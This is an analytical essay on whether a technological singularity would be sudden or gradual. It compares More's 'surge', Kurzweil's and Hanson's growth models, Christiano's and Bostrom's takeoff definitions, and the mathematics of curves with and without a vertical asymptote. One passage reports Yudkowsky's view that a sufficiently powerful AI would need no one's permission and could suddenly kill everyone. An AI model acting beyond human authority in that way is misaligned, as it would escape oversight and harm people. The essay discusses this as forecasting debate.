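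Max More expected a superintelligence to become one of many participants in the economy. It would slightly speed up the activities around it, and these would speed up others, so the whole economy would accelerate without reaching a point where the old rules stopped applying. He concluded, "Even if superintelligence appears discontinuously, the effects on the world will be continuous."

Max More thought the economy's acceleration would depend on how many superintelligences were at work and how far they outperformed everyone else. He thought a single one would make no dramatic difference beside billions of enhanced people and the corporations that linked their minds together. He considered closer integration of humans and machines the most likely route to superintelligence, and he accepted that this could spread quickly and speed up change.

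More's remarks about a lone superintelligence might not apply for long, which is a problem for his argument. A human genius takes decades to raise and educate, but anyone who has one digital mind and enough hardware can run many copies of it. A world with a single superintelligence might therefore soon have millions.

The physicist and science-fiction writer Gregory Benford made a similar argument more briefly in the comment that opens the 1998 collection, writing that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". In physics, a resistive term represents something like friction, and adding one to an equation can stop a quantity from becoming infinite. Benford had in mind glitches, failures of power and support, and the hostility of people left behind. He thought that most of humanity would take no part in a singularity, and that those who did would still depend on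 the rest for physical power. Vinge was curious what form the resistive term would take but disagreed about the dependence, because he thought superhumans would soon have their own infrastructure.

Benford's "every" is too strong, because friction that stays small while the force driving growth gets stronger only delays the runaway. To prevent one, friction has to grow along with that force. The same test applies to each of More's brakes. A shortage of programmers stops mattering once machines can program, but a trial that has to follow patients for five years still takes five years, however clever the people or machines that designed the drug.

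Other participants in the 1998 discussion disagreed about how much society would resist change. Vinge expected new technologies to be so superior and so easy to install that even companies with huge investments in older ones would have to adopt them. Finney imagined laboratories producing ideas far faster than society could absorb them, with some people pushing ahead while others hung back. He called the resulting strain "social shear" and warned that it often ends in catastrophe. Hanson replied that there had always been many more ideas than anyone could implement, and that the rate at which people could absorb change had long been one limit on economic growth. If he was right, a flood of new ideas would raise growth by less than one would expect from their number.

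Sandberg's comment bears on Vinge's point about separate infrastructure. Advanced projects need specialists in many fields, and a small group would struggle to get far ahead of everyone else in all of them. Sandberg guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing indefinitely was somewhere between a small nation and the entire world economy in size. If he was right, superhumans who wanted independence would have to build something on the scale of a country. Copied minds could supply the specialists, but the superhumans would still need mines, power stations and factories.

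### The surge as a third kind of singularity

More ended his 1998 comment with the words "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity". Four years later, he used the terms differently. More and Kurzweil (2002), in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, compared their forecasts in a long written exchange, and More began by distinguishing three kinds of singularity:

- **A prediction horizon:** this may be a fixed date, or it may move as people approach it.
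- **An AI singularity:** superintelligent machines follow immediately after human-level ones and leave people behind, unless they choose to raise people to their own level.
- **A surge:** technology keeps accelerating and transforms the human condition rapidly, but without a discontinuity.

More now said that he did expect a singularity, of the third kind. He used the word because the passage from human to posthuman would be very short by historical standards, like a phase transition, and would be an unprecedented break with the past. Posthuman life would also be so different that people today could probably understand little of it. But the rate of change would never have to come anywhere near infinity.

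In a surge, people can become posthuman in stages, and different people can be at different stages at the same time. Max More thought it fairly likely, for example, that people would achieve very long lives before superintelligence. An AI singularity depends on the arrival of a self-improving machine, but a surge may have no such single event, only a period in which ageing, intelligence and emotional life come under human control at different times. More placed this period no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, with a best guess around the middle of the century.

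His terminology therefore changed more than his forecast did. A decade later, he again contrasted the two terms. 33rd Square's *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012) quotes his complaint that the singularity seemed "a little bit too 'singular'", because it assumed that all the technologies would converge and take off at the same pace. He thought a surge was more likely, and added that it might trail off. Kurzweil, by contrast, expected exponential growth to continue until machine intelligence far exceeded that of all humanity.

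More also objected to the idea of a sudden singularity on practical grounds. He feared it would attract "Passive Singularitarians", who treat the event as a form of salvation. People who expect a singularity to arrive on a particular date through others' work have no reason to take responsibility for the future. More already knew of life-extension advocates who apparently neither exercised nor ate well, because they were counting on medicine to cure ageing before they died. He thought Vinge's talk of throwing away all the old rules in the blink of an eye came dangerously close to encouraging belief in a "Future Rapture".

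Kurzweil also disliked passivity, but he suggested that people might long for salvation because they are meant to anticipate the singularity. More replied that nobody had designed humans for such a purpose, and he thought the longing could be a side effect of the desire to understand and solve problems. More's worry about passivity is a good reason to describe the future carefully, but it is not evidence about how fast the future will arrive, since a sudden singularity could still happen even if expecting one made people complacent.

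### Kurzweil on wars, depressions and adoption

More argued that forecasters who rely on technical trends ignore the economic, political, cultural and psychological factors that could slow progress. Kurzweil answered that two world wars, the Cold War and many economic and social upheavals had not made "the slightest dent" in the main technological trends. He wrote that even the Great Depression was only a small deviation from exponential growth, and that the economy later returned to where it would have been without it.

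More compared cultural and religious resistance to stones in a stream, which the water flows around. For instance, he said that restrictions on stem-cell research had led scientists to look for ways of converting one type of cell directly into another. He expected organisations that could not adapt to lose out to those that could. He added that farmers who still ploughed with oxen had not appreciably slowed Intel's work on microprocessors.

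Max More thought that Kurzweil's curves might describe the invention of new technologies very well, but not their full implementation and effects. Steel mills, electricity, the telephone and the internet had all taken decades to have widespread effects after their introduction. In his work advising businesses on how to deal with change, More had seen many fail with customer relationship management software. The software worked, but the companies had not redesigned their processes or their employees' incentives to suit it.

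Kurzweil's evidence mostly concerns invention. A chart of computing power per dollar cannot show whether buyers use their computers well. His example of the oxen supports both him and More, because chips can improve quickly while some people's lives stay much the same. The farmers in that example matter if a singularity is a break in human history, but not if it is only a break in the development of chips.

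Kurzweil's figures on adoption are more directly relevant to More's argument. He measured the time from a technology's invention until a quarter of Americans used it, and found that this time was getting shorter. Sandberg had made the same observation in 1998. Swedes nicknamed the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear" in the 1980s, but a sizeable part of the population had one by the time Sandberg wrote. More accepted that the lag was, for the most part, shrinking.

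But these figures measure how many people use a technology, and More was also concerned with what they do with it. Someone can buy a mobile phone and start using it the same day, but a factory or a hospital may have to rearrange its work, retrain its staff and reassign responsibilities before a new system is of much use. Adoption times can therefore fall much faster than the time a technology takes to change how an economy works.

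More and Kurzweil also disagreed about what happens when technologies advance at different rates. More believed that the slower ones would hold back the faster ones, and pointed to the slow improvement of programming languages and tools. Kurzweil accepted that the rates differed but denied that this slowed the faster technologies. By his own estimates, the productivity of software development doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled about every year. At those rates, software productivity would grow fourfold over twelve years, and processor price-performance about 4,000-fold. Programming would soon take up most of the time on any project that needs both, as More's view implies.

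These disagreements made little difference to the dates More and Kurzweil predicted. More guessed that the factors slowing the transition might delay it by a couple of years or by as much as 20. Kurzweil expected the singularity around 2045 and calculated that he and More were perhaps five years apart. He also reported that he and Moravec had compared growth equations and found that small changes in the assumptions determine whether growth ever becomes infinite.

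More conceded a point that works against a smooth surge, since he expected people eventually to understand and control their own thoughts, emotions and social processes well enough for these to stop slowing progress. That would probably happen close to the singularity, so Kurzweil's models might overstate early progress and understate the last stages, when practice caught up with technology. If a large stock of unused inventions had built up by the time these human limits disappeared, the final change would be steeper than if there had been no delay.

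### AI workers who do the implementing

More assumes that a superintelligence has to rely on slower workers to carry out its plans, but millions of AI workers might do this instead. *the next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, makes part of this argument. It describes a first stage in which AI research speeds itself up through better software, which the researcher Tom Davidson guesses has a 50 per cent chance of happening. Fields that need little physical labour, such as mathematics, would then progress massively. A shortage of physical labour would still hold back the economy as a whole, but very intelligent machines could direct the available labour as efficiently as possible and use simulations to make up for some of the shortage.

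This reply is effective against the delays More observed in companies. AI workers could install the new software, redesign procedures around it and train the remaining staff. They could also run new companies, which would have no old habits to unlearn and could take customers from slower ones. This competition would be weaker where the law limits who may enter a market, or where a new company would first have to build something like a railway or an electricity grid.

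Simulations help most where scientists already understand the process they are simulating. Engineers can test much of an aircraft's design on a computer because they know the physics of airflow well. Predicting every effect of a new drug would require knowledge that researchers still get largely from experiments and trials.

The remaining delays limit how much AI can speed up progress. Suppose a project takes ten years, with six spent on thinking, planning and coordination and four on construction, experiments and official approval. If AI workers reduced the first six years to almost nothing, the project would still take about four years, so progress would be only two and a half times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, they would also have to cut the other four years to one.

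More expects slow institutions to slow change, but change could also outpace them. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, an intelligence explosion would force the world to deal with major challenges much faster than human institutions are designed to, leaving no time for long deliberation or for learning by trial and error. Institutions can delay change when people need their permission to go ahead. A drug regulator can delay a medicine because companies may not sell it without approval. But a parliament that takes five years to pass a law on a new technology may not delay the technology at all during that time.

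### A compressed century

A later account from outside the transhumanist movement resembles More's. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagined millions of copies of an AI that was more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and worked many times faster than a person. He called them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He rejected the idea that they would transform the world within seconds or days, which he identified with the singularity, because they would run into physical and practical limits. He also rejected the idea that they would hardly speed up progress.

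Amodei asked how much extra intelligence helps with a given task when other things are also in short supply. He named five limiting factors:

- Cells, animals, machines and people all work at their own speed, so experiments take time.
- Some fields lack data, and more intelligence cannot always make up for this.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful mind could predict them only slightly better than people can.
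- Laws, habits and people's unwillingness to change can block a technology that works.
- The laws of physics rule some things out altogether.

More had named the first and fourth of these in 1998. Amodei added that many of the limits would loosen with time. For example, an AI could invent faster experiments or find a way to work without data it could not get. Only the laws of physics would remain fixed. Amodei's argument is more careful than More's because it separates delays a superintelligence could shorten from those it could not.

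Amodei estimated that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". He assumed that AI would do all of a biologist's work, including designing experiments, directing the people or robots who ran them and inventing new ways to measure things. He also thought that much of the progress in biology came from a small number of discoveries, many of which people could have made earlier. For example, scientists had known of CRISPR, a part of bacterial immune systems, since the 1980s, but took about another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

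Amodei's estimate amounts to roughly a tenfold acceleration. For the ten-year project, this assumes that AI can remove most of the waiting as well as most of the thinking time. The estimate is for research, and Amodei was less confident that AI would bring economic growth to poor countries, where corruption and weak institutions get in the way. Like More, he therefore expected invention to speed up more reliably than its benefits would spread.

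### Institutions that set the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected much slower change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" did not mean unimportant. They distinguished between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and the adoption and spread of those products through the economy. Fast progress at one stage does not guarantee equally fast progress at the next. They expected the economic effects to take decades because people, organisations and institutions have to change first.

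Electric power was one of their examples. Factory owners gained little from simply replacing a central steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came only after they redesigned their factories and reorganised the work, which took decades. More describes the same kind of delay with business computers.

AI workers might shorten these delays by doing the implementation themselves, but the results of much of that work are hard to check. A computer can check a proof or test a program, but no automatic test shows whether a hospital has reorganised its wards well. If AI proves weaker at such open-ended work, people will have to do much of the implementation, and the obstacles More describes will remain. If it proves just as good, the remaining delays will come from physical processes and from decisions people choose to keep for themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor's historical examples cannot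 settle which will happen, because no earlier technology could help install itself.

### Evidence from adoption and productivity

More returned to the subject in 2025 with two essays in a series on the singularity, *Putting Brakes on the Singularity* in June and *The Non-Singular Singularity* in August. The first title echoes the "braking factors" of his exchange with Kurzweil. In the August essay, More distinguishes accelerating change, an intelligence explosion and a prediction horizon. He asks whether people should expect an explosion once they have artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work). He also asks whether they could keep the accelerating change while avoiding the explosion and the horizon. More had forecast a surge without a singularity in 1998, and in this essay he also treats it as something people might try to bring about.

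More has also grown more cautious about the near future. In *A conversation with Max More*, Giulio Prisco, a friend from the Extropian mailing list, reports that More doubted current large language models would lead to superintelligence or solve problems as complex as ageing in the immediate future. More added that regulation and culture often slow the adoption of a technology, which then follows a gradual S-shaped curve. Prisco, by contrast, had once found the Extropians' timelines unrealistic, but recent AI had made him much more optimistic. More's argument about a slow world would still apply if language models did become superintelligent.

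One reader of the August essay questioned whether technological change was accelerating at all. By the reader's figures, productivity in the United States grew by 110 per cent between 1950 and 1985 (about 2.1 per cent a year) and by 79 per cent between 1985 and 2020 (about 1.7 per cent a year). It grew by 39 per cent from 1990 to 2005 (about 2.2 per cent a year) and by 21 per cent from 2005 to 2020 (about 1.3 per cent a year). The reader claimed that in any two consecutive periods of equal length since 1950, productivity grew faster in the earlier one.

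The reader's own numbers contradict that last claim. They imply growth of only about 6 per cent from 1985 to 1990, or a little over 1 per cent a year. Growth must therefore have sped up at some point in the following 15 years. This fits More's statement that the effect of computers on productivity became evident only in the mid-1990s, after companies had reorganised to use them.

Productivity grew more slowly after 2005 even though computers kept improving. This fits poorly with Kurzweil's argument that exponential progress in technology drives exponential growth in the economy. The slowdown gives More only limited support, because it could reflect either a long delay before the technology takes effect or a technology that matters less than electricity or the car did. A commenter on the essay accepted that there was no trend towards faster economic growth and no sign yet that AI had changed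 this, but added that many who expect a singularity predict a break in the trend, which past averages cannot rule out.

AI itself shows the difference between using a technology and depending on it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT, in which about 40 per cent of American adults said they had used generative AI. But most of them used it rarely, so it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. These figures support both Kurzweil's prediction that people would take up new information technology ever faster and More's prediction that its use at work would lag behind.

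The survey describes an early stage, when people mostly used AI as a tool for individual tasks. It cannot show how long the lag will last once AI agents can take over whole jobs, including introducing AI into companies. In the 1990s, the gains from computers did not arrive until managers had reorganised their companies. If AI shortens that delay from decades to a few years, the brakes will still have worked as More described, but the surge will be much steeper than the earlier examples suggest.

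## How fast a change can be and still count as gradual

Whether a change is gradual depends on the timescale. Ten years is about two terms of a parliament, but it would be too short to see on a graph of human history. More's surge could last years or centuries, and part of that range overlaps with what other writers call a singularity. Comparing such forecasts requires knowing what each writer is timing and what they consider a long time.

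### Timing the transition in years

Vinge gave different figures for how long a soft takeoff would take. Hanson's 1998 critique quotes him as giving it "about a century", and contrasts this with a change "in a month or two". The shorter figure comes from Vinge's 1993 essay, where it refers to the time after the singularity arrives rather than the length of the change. Vinge wrote there that a month or two, or a day or two, after the singularity, people would be in the posthuman era. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he shortened the soft takeoff to "years" and gave the hard one perhaps less than 100 hours.

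In the same talk, Vinge described a hard takeoff as coming without obvious precursors and compared its onset to an avalanche or an earthquake. A soft takeoff might be so gradual that people would disagree about when it began and ended. The length of the transition doesn't determine how much warning people get. If it takes ten years but nobody recognises it until eight years in, people have two years to respond.

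In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom sorted takeoffs into three classes by duration. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. People would have almost no chance to deliberate, and most might not notice anything until it was over. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, so people could use existing institutions but would struggle to build new ones. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which would give people time for politics, training and experiment.

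Other sources classify takeoff speeds differently. *AI takeoff*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, describes a soft takeoff as lasting "years or decades", which overlaps with both Bostrom's moderate and slow classes. A five-year passage from human-level AI to superintelligence would therefore go by several names.

| Scheme | Name for a five-year passage |
|---|---|
| Vinge, as Hanson quoted him in 1998 | Far too short for a soft takeoff |
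| Vinge in 2005 | Soft takeoff |
| Bostrom | Moderate takeoff |
| LessWrong | Soft takeoff |
| Wood | Short enough for a singularity, which may take up to a decade |
| More | Surge |

All these schemes also need a starting point, and "human-level" is a vague one because machines beat people at arithmetic long before they could hold a conversation. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. Assuming that AI reached the upper threshold by 2100, he gave a 50 per cent chance that this would take less than three years and an 80 per cent chance that it would take less than ten. His estimate covers what AI can do, so slow adoption by companies would not lengthen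 the takeoff.

### Christiano's economic test

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano used economic growth as the measure instead. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He applied the same ratio to other intervals, so an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

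Output that doubles in n years grows by 2^(1/n) − 1 each year. This is about 19 per cent a year for a four-year doubling and 100 per cent for a one-year doubling. In the mid-2020s, the world economy has grown by roughly 3 per cent a year, fast enough to double in about 23 years. The growth rate would have to rise about sixfold for output to double in four years and more than thirtyfold for it to double in one.

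The word "complete" in the definition means that the four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling begins. If the two intervals could overlap, every takeoff would pass the test, because output that doubles in one year, without having shrunk over the previous three, has also at least doubled over those four years.

Suppose growth starts at an ordinary 3 per cent and the rate doubles every year, to 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 and then 192 per cent. Output more than doubles over the four years from 6 to 48 per cent (1.06 × 1.12 × 1.24 × 1.48 ≈ 2.18), and the first one-year doubling comes after that. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, although the economy nearly triples in the seventh year. If the rate quadrupled every year instead, from 3 per cent to 12, 48 and 192, the takeoff would be fast.

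Few people outside the debate would call either of these slow. Christiano warned that a slow takeoff would leave only a few years to respond. He claimed that weaker AI would transform the world before very powerful AI existed, so a slow takeoff in his sense could bring large effects sooner. A LessWrong post, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, proposes the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead. In a smooth takeoff, people use each generation of AI to help build the next, whereas in a sharp one they don't seriously do so until near the end.

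The research group AI Impacts applied Christiano's test to the past. Its *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* looks for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having doubled earlier in four times as many. It reports two apparent cases. Output doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. It doubled again between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. The figures for such early dates are sparse, and in May 2020 AI Impacts added a note that the spreadsheet behind the result was temporarily wrong. Because the test compares a change with the growth before it and sets no limit in years, the spread of farming was a fast takeoff that lasted for millennia, if the finding holds, and the Industrial Revolution was a slow one that took a few centuries.

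Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that output would give any warning. Debating the essay with Christiano in 2021, he expected growth to stay at around 5 per cent a year until a powerful AI suddenly killed everyone. His explanation resembles More's viscosity. He wrote that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the wait was "bureaucratic time rather than technology time". He thought weaker AI would run into the same delays and so barely show up in economic statistics, while a sufficiently powerful AI would not need anyone's permission. On this view, the delays More described would hide the approach of a sudden change but not prevent it.

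Yudkowsky also argued that continuous progress in a technology need not produce continuous effects. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was almost able to do so, but it produced nowhere near as much power. This example shows that an abrupt effect is possible, but not that AI has a comparable threshold. Christiano expected developers to find profitable uses for systems at every level below any such threshold.

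*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example in which the technology itself has no threshold. An AI's effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about its progress, and when it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. The AI improves at the same rate in both years, but only in the second does it surpass the people it works alongside.

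An economy can behave in a similar way. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, another LessWrong post, divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. Suppose the AI part begins as one-thousandth of output and doubles every year, while the rest grows by 3 per cent a year. Total growth starts at 3.1 per cent and rises to 5.6 per cent after five years, 19 per cent after eight and 45 per cent after ten. Each part grows at a constant rate, but total growth speeds up because the AI part becomes a larger share of output.

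### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson used estimates of world output going back two million years. For most of that time, these are estimates of population, since nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. He found that three growth modes, each with a constant doubling time, fitted the data well. He updated the figures for a general audience in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008).

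| Mode | Doubling time in the 1998 paper (revised 2000) | Doubling time in 2008 | Doublings, by the 2008 count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 224,000 years | About 250,000 years | 9 |
| Farming | 909 years | About 900 years | 7 |
| Industry | 6.3 years, once fully established | About 15 years | 10 so far |

Growth within a mode is smooth because it comes from many small improvements. Hanson argues in IEEE Spectrum that even a spectacular gain in one part of a complex system usually improves the whole only a little. The world economy has more parts than any other human system, so no single invention stands out in the record of its growth between 1950 and 2003. In his view, even fire, writing and computers did not change the basic growth rate. Only a very few innovations did, including whatever made farming and industry possible.

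Hanson modelled the switches by combining the old mode's output x and the new mode's output y in the formula (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). When a is 1, the outputs add up. When a is larger, the modes compete and the larger one produces nearly all the output, so the switch is sharp. When a is close to 0, each mode makes the other more productive, and growth speeds up slowly. The best fit gave an a of 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry. Hanson found this plausible because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, while better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied farmers with better tools.

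The formula also shows how long each switch took. The combined growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, and the new mode's weight is y^a / (x^a + y^a). This weight rises from 10 to 90 per cent in 2 ln 9 / (a × d), where d is the difference between the two continuous growth rates. With Hanson's values, this rise took about 2,400 years for farming and 430 years for industry.

The switch to farming therefore lasted about a hundred generations, and nobody alive at the time would have noticed a break. Yet it took only about 1 per cent of the time foragers' output had taken to double, so it looks like a sharp corner on a graph covering two million years. Hanson calls both switches singularities for this reason, although a historian tracking either one decade by decade would have found only gradual change.

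The earlier switches made growth roughly 250 times and 60 times faster. In a 2008 article, Hanson infers that another switch would leave the world economy doubling every week to month. If the switch were as gradual, relative to the speed of growth, as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling annually within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth. It might grow a millionfold in the next two years.

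Hanson thinks the most likely cause is machines that can do most mental work as well as people can. Human labour is the economy's scarcest resource, and factories could make these machines far faster than parents and schools can raise and train people. His forecast does not require machines to become smarter than people. Hanson, one of the main critics of Vinge's runaway, expects a sudden economic change without a rapid rise in intelligence, which is almost the reverse of More's position.

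The estimate of a week to a month does not follow from the figures given with it. If output doubles every 15 years and growth becomes 60 to 250 times faster, the new doubling time is between three weeks and three months. A week to a month fits the 6.3-year industrial doubling time in the earlier paper better, but recent growth casts doubt on that figure. In the same model, the industrial mode overtakes the farming mode in 2020, with growth at about 5.7 per cent a year and rising, but the actual rate has stayed closer to 3 per cent.

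A more basic objection is that the forecast rests on very few transitions. History contains two, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. Hanson got a third by including the growth of animal brains before humans, though he conceded that brain size isn't directly comparable with economic output. The three speed-ups gave next doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks, which he called "a remarkably precise estimate", but three similar numbers can easily be a coincidence. A simpler model, which added four exponential terms, fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7. Its estimates of the next doubling time ranged from about 18 days to four years.

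Hanson's summaries have varied accordingly. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), a message to the Extropians, gave a range from one month to four years. In the abstract of another version of the paper, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days. He admits that the earliest transitions are speculative and that it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue. A single curve that keeps getting steeper also fits much of the same history, and if that curve is right, there were no separate switches to extrapolate from. Still, the growth rate has risen by large factors before, so steady growth over the past century is not good evidence that it can't happen again.

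### One pace under several names

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that the takeoff had already started. He expected it to be undramatic for those living through it, because "the singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly". He described progress as one smooth curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. He expected each new ability to amaze people, who would soon take it for granted. He also thought that AI might let researchers do a decade's work in a year or even a month.

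In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse used a more violent term, "explosion", for a similar pace. They argued that AI could soon drive a century's worth of technological progress in a decade or less. To illustrate this, they asked readers to imagine everything discovered and invented in the century after 1925 arriving within ten years. The six and a half years between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb would have shrunk to about eight months.

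A decade of research in a year and a century of progress in a decade are both tenfold accelerations. Amodei's compressed century, which he presented as an alternative to the singularity, is also tenfold at its upper end. Three forecasts of about the same speed have therefore been labeled "singularity", "intelligence explosion" and "not a singularity".

The labels are partly compatible because they describe different things. "Intelligence explosion" refers to a cause, and the explosion could take years. Altman's "gentle" describes how the change feels to people who adapt as it happens. Amodei rejected a transformation within seconds or days, which Altman did not predict either. The three differ more over whether people will cope than over speed, although the labels alone suggest a disagreement about speed.

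### Whose clock matters

By historical standards, all these forecasts are sudden, as are most versions of More's surge. In Hanson's model, the switch to industry took about 430 years, and no earlier society had to absorb a century of invention in a decade. But history can also be measured in doublings of output. By that measure, the foraging, farming and industrial eras have been of similar length, at nine, seven and ten doublings. An economy that doubled every fortnight would go through ten doublings in five months, so by the same measure those months would be as eventful as the whole industrial era.

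To an upload that ran a thousand times faster than a human brain, two weeks would seem like 38 years, so an economy that doubled every two weeks would seem to grow more slowly than today's economy does to us. Even Vinge's hard takeoff of 100 hours would last more than eleven years for the upload, long enough to study the change and make plans. A transhumanist who expects to become such an upload could sincerely call the transition gradual.

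Other people would still live through the same 100 hours at their own speed, and some processes would take the same calendar time for everyone. To the fast mind, a human pregnancy would seem to last 750 years. The speed of a mind's thoughts affects how the transition would seem from inside, but it isn't enough to show whether there has been a break in human history.

How quickly institutions can react is a better guide to whether a change is gradual than the shape of the growth curve. If people can notice a change, argue about it, act and correct their mistakes before the next one arrives, they still have some control over events. If change came ten times faster than it does now, a law that took five years to pass would be out of date by what is now fifty years of change. American and Soviet leaders would have had the equivalent of 31 hours, rather than thirteen days, to find a way to avoid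 war during the Cuban missile crisis. By this standard, a transition that takes a century is gradual and one that takes a week is sudden.

The answer is less clear for a decade, because institutions differ in speed and some could become faster. Hanson expected fast machine minds to take over key decisions from slow human committees. That would shorten reaction times, but people would have kept up only by handing those decisions to machines. Even without such help, a central bank can change interest rates within a day, so it could respond many times in a decade. But a child who started primary school at the beginning of the decade would still be at school when it ended.

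## Growth curves with and without a vertical asymptote

A vertical asymptote is a date at which a growth equation gives an infinite value. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and More described his surge as a rise that doesn't need one. Measuring time in days instead of decades can make a rise look more gradual, but it cannot remove an asymptote. Curves with and without an asymptote can look alike for a long time and follow from nearly the same assumptions, so telling them apart takes some mathematics.

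### The blow-up condition

Let A measure ability, such as the capability of an AI system or a society's stock of useful knowledge. The simplest model of feedback makes the growth rate of A depend only on its present level, so dA/dt = f(A). If greater ability makes further improvement easier, f rises with A.

A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time to climb from one level to a higher one is the integral of 1/f(A) between the two. If this integral stays finite as the upper level goes to infinity, A passes every finite level before a fixed date, and the curve has a vertical asymptote at that date. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the blow-up condition. He adds that f must stay above zero all the way up, since A would never get past a level at which its growth stopped.

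Three functions show how the test works:

- If f(A) = A, the integral is ln A, which has no upper limit, so there is no asymptote.
- If f(A) = A ln A, the integral is ln(ln A). This grows extremely slowly and is still only about 5.4 when A is 1 followed by a hundred zeros. But it has no upper limit either, so again there is no asymptote.
- If f(A) = A², the integral from 1 upwards is 1 − 1/A. This never exceeds 1, so A becomes infinite after one unit of time.

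Suppose three curves all start at A = 1 with a growth rate of 10 per cent a year. The middle curve uses 1 + ln A instead of ln A, because ln 1 is zero and growth would otherwise never begin.

| Curve | f(A) | A after t years | Time to grow a thousandfold | Time to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.1A | e^(0.1t) | 69 years | 138 years |
| Double exponential | 0.1A(1 + ln A) | e^(e^(0.1t) − 1) | 21 years | 27 years |
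| Hyperbolic | 0.1A² | 10/(10 − t) | Four days short of 10 years | Five minutes short of 10 years |

Substituting u = 1 + ln A turns the middle equation into du/dt = 0.1u, so u grows exponentially. Since A = e^(u − 1), the curve is a double exponential, because its exponent grows exponentially.

The double exponential and the hyperbola are both super-exponential, meaning their percentage growth rates rise without limit. When A reaches 1,000, the double exponential is growing at 79 per cent a year and the hyperbola at 10,000 per cent. The hyperbola's first doubling takes 5 years, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25, and all its doublings together take no more than 10 years. The double exponential's first three doublings take 5.3, 3.4 and 2.6 years. Its nth doubling eventually takes about 10/n years, and because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, its doublings can keep getting shorter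 without producing an asymptote.

A curve without a vertical asymptote can grow faster over the range that matters than a curve with one. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved the equation for exponents slightly above 1. As the exponent falls towards 1, the asymptote moves further into the future but never disappears. With an exponent of 1.01 and the same starting rate of 10 per cent, the asymptote is at year 1000. The first thousandfold gain takes 67 years, only two fewer than for the plain exponential, and a century of rough data would not be enough to tell the two curves apart. The double exponential, which has no vertical asymptote, achieves the same gain in 21 years.

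Ord's table of growth rates includes an even stranger case, in which f grows as e^A. If that curve starts at A = 1 with a growth rate of 10 per cent a year, it also becomes infinite in year 10, but an hour before then A has only reached about 12. Estimating how much time people would have to react therefore requires knowing when a curve passes particular levels, as well as whether it has an asymptote.

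A narrow band of functions like A ln A lies between the exponential and the curves with an asymptote. Moravec found that multiplying by one more logarithm gives a triple exponential, and that he could apparently keep adding such factors without producing an asymptote. Raising the last factor to any power above 1 does produce one. Economists who model research usually make f a power of A, with an exponent that reflects how hard new ideas are to find. Their equations exclude this band because every power above 1 gives an asymptote.

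Ord suggests how a real process could fall within the band. In his example, A is the number of AI researchers, and each researcher's productivity grows in proportion to log A, so their combined output is proportional to A log A. He concedes that the band is narrow in equations of this kind, because a little duplicated effort would push growth out of it.

### Kurzweil and Moravec's equations

Kurzweil and Moravec explored these differences in 1999, and Kurzweil recounted their discussion in his 2002 exchange with More. He wrote V for the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys and W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that V is proportional to W and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Together these assumptions give dW/dt = kW, which is ordinary exponential growth.

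Kurzweil then let spending on computers grow exponentially as well, at a constant rate g. The equation becomes dW/dt = k e^(gt) W. His printed solution for W is a constant multiplied by (b^(ct))^(dt), which he called a double exponential. But the exponents multiply, so this expression equals b^(cdt²). Its growth rate rises linearly, whereas that of a true double exponential rises exponentially.

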